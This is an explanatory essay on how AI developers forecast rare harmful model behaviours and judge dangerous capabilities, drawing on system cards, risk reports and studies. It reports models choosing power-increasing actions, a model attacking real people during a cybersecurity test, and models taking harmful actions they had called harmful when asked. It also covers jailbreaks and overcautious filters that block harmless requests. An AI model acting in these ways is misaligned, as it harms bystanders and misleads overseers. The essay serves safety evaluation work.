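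Despite these arguments, a developer can estimate how likely a particular behaviour is. But a test may use a thousand queries, while the public sends deployed models billions a day, so a behaviour that never appears in the test may appear often in use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues try to close this gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They start from the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A query that a model refuses almost every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Measuring these small probabilities is informative even when every answer in the test is harmless.

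Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability tends to grow in a regular way:

−ln *p* = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

Here *p* is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, and *c* and *k* are positive constants. The method fits the constants to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extends the curve to larger values of *n*. In the simplified example below, the first two rows come from a test and the rest come from the curve. Each tenfold increase in queries reduces −ln *p* by a third.

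| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

Small probabilities also matter, because they add up. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

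The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. This is an advantage for safety because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

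Researchers also forecast how often a model would choose an undesirable action, such as one that increased its own power, under different standing instructions from developers. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when none of the instructions in the test had made the model favour the undesirable action, which is when developers most need a forecast.

All of this assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same mix. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the mix changes, and their method does not correct for it. Suppose one query in 100,000 comes from an automated tool for attacking models. A test of 1,000 queries has only about a 1% chance of including one, while a million queries in use would include about ten. The ten highest probabilities in the test would then provide no information about the queries that mattered most. If people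 invented the tool after the model's release, a larger test beforehand would not have helped.

Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This would catch gradual changes better than sudden ones. The largest deployments they studied were only about a thousand times the size of the tests, and real deployments are far larger. The method also needs a target behaviour, so it cannot forecast one that nobody has thought to look for.

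### Asking a model what it would do

The forecasts of undesirable actions used multiple-choice questions, and Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers may not match its behaviour elsewhere. One reason to take that warning seriously is that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test.

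In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. They let models carry on with the task and separately asked them about the same action. Six of the seven models often took the action in cases where, when asked, they said it would harm real people.

The gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. Even this narrower result is evidence against using a questionnaire to predict behaviour. A model that answers correctly can recognise a harmful action when someone draws attention to it, but may still take that action in the middle of a long task.

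### When a test can't rule a capability out

Several AI companies have safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and specify the precautions the company will take if a model reaches one. A low score on a hard enough test used to be good evidence that a model was below a threshold, but that evidence disappears once the test is saturated, meaning that models score near the top of it. Anthropic's system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of running a covert influence campaign. A version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The card notes that the test appears saturated and relies on simulation. A high score on such a test doesn't establish that the model could manipulate real people, but the test no longer provides evidence that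 it couldn't.

One response is to act as though the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones, and has released it with expanded biological safeguards.

Adding safeguards against a capability that a search has failed to find makes sense when leaving out necessary safeguards would do much more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose adding safeguards loses 1 unit of value and leaving out necessary ones loses 10. The developer should then add them whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above 10%. They are worth adding if a failed search still leaves that chance at 33%, but not if a more reliable search lowers it to 5%. The loss from a missed weapons capability could be far more than ten times the loss from adding safeguards,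 which would justify acting on a much smaller chance.

This caution burdens legitimate users, such as biologists, whose ordinary questions a model may refuse. The approach also becomes harder to sustain at higher thresholds, where the precautions may be very expensive or may not yet exist. A developer that had to stop a release whenever it could not rule out a capability would have a strong incentive to find a reason to rule it out.

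### How wide a margin

A developer can also leave more room for error. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) while it worked to stop its classifiers from wrongly flagging so many harmless requests.

A wider margin can prevent harm even if nobody knows exactly what the model can do, but it can also block many harmless requests. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous. A narrow filter catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests, or about 1,000. A wider filter catches 98 but wrongly blocks 1%, or about 10,000. The wider filter therefore stops eight more dangerous requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile to keep someone from building a weapon, but may not be to prevent a minor nuisance.

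Developers can build a margin into their tests by setting the warning level below the dangerous one. This works if capability rises in small steps, but a new model that makes a large jump may pass both levels at once. A saturated test also can't show how much of the margin is left.

### The judgement of experts and staff

When tests don't settle a question, someone has to make a judgment. In July, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 said that the model did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, because it was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. In September, the card for Opus 5.5 said the same of that model. It explained the decision on novel weapons by noting that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the failings that Anthropic thought disqualified Mythos 5.1.

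Experts can consider failures that a score hides, such as one fatal error in a mostly sound plan. Naming the weaknesses is especially useful because testers can check whether the next model still has them. However, a weakness may come from poor elicitation, and a user with better prompts or tools might overcome it.

Both cards also compare the new model with one that Anthropic had already assessed. This is quick, and reasonable if the two models are very similar, but any error in the earlier assessment carries over. Small differences also accumulate. If each of five successive releases is 5% better than the model before it, the fifth is 28% better than the model that preceded all five, even though no single comparison looks alarming.

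Judgements near a threshold can also become outdated quickly. The Opus 5.5 card, published on 22 September, says Anthropic's internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR, whose assessment of the company ended five weeks later, could not rule out a doubling.

Companies also survey employees who use their models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists such a survey among its tests of autonomy, alongside programming and AI research tasks. These surveys draw on daily use and take much less time than writing new tests.

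The samples are usually small, though. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 had only 16 respondents, who all said the model could not replace an entry-level colleague. Even if the company had chosen them at random, that result would be compatible with up to about 17% of all its researchers thinking otherwise. A larger survey would narrow that range but would not correct a mistake that most respondents shared. The developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster. Employees may also want their company to release the model. Outside experts have less of a stake in the answer, but they usually have less experience with the model and depend on the company for access.

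### From thresholds to overall risk

*Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis than before on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. If a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic has to discuss how it affects the latest risk report.

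A broad judgement of risk is suitable when tests can neither confirm nor rule out a capability. A model with a dangerous ability may still pose little risk if safeguards work and it has no tendency to misuse the ability. But outsiders can more easily hold a company to a definite threshold than to a broad judgement. Anthropic has also revised its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, so anyone comparing two assessments has to check which version each one used.

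An overall assessment also relies more on predicting behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The second claim is based partly on experience with the company's earlier models. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, the good behaviour of earlier models would be weak evidence about the next one.
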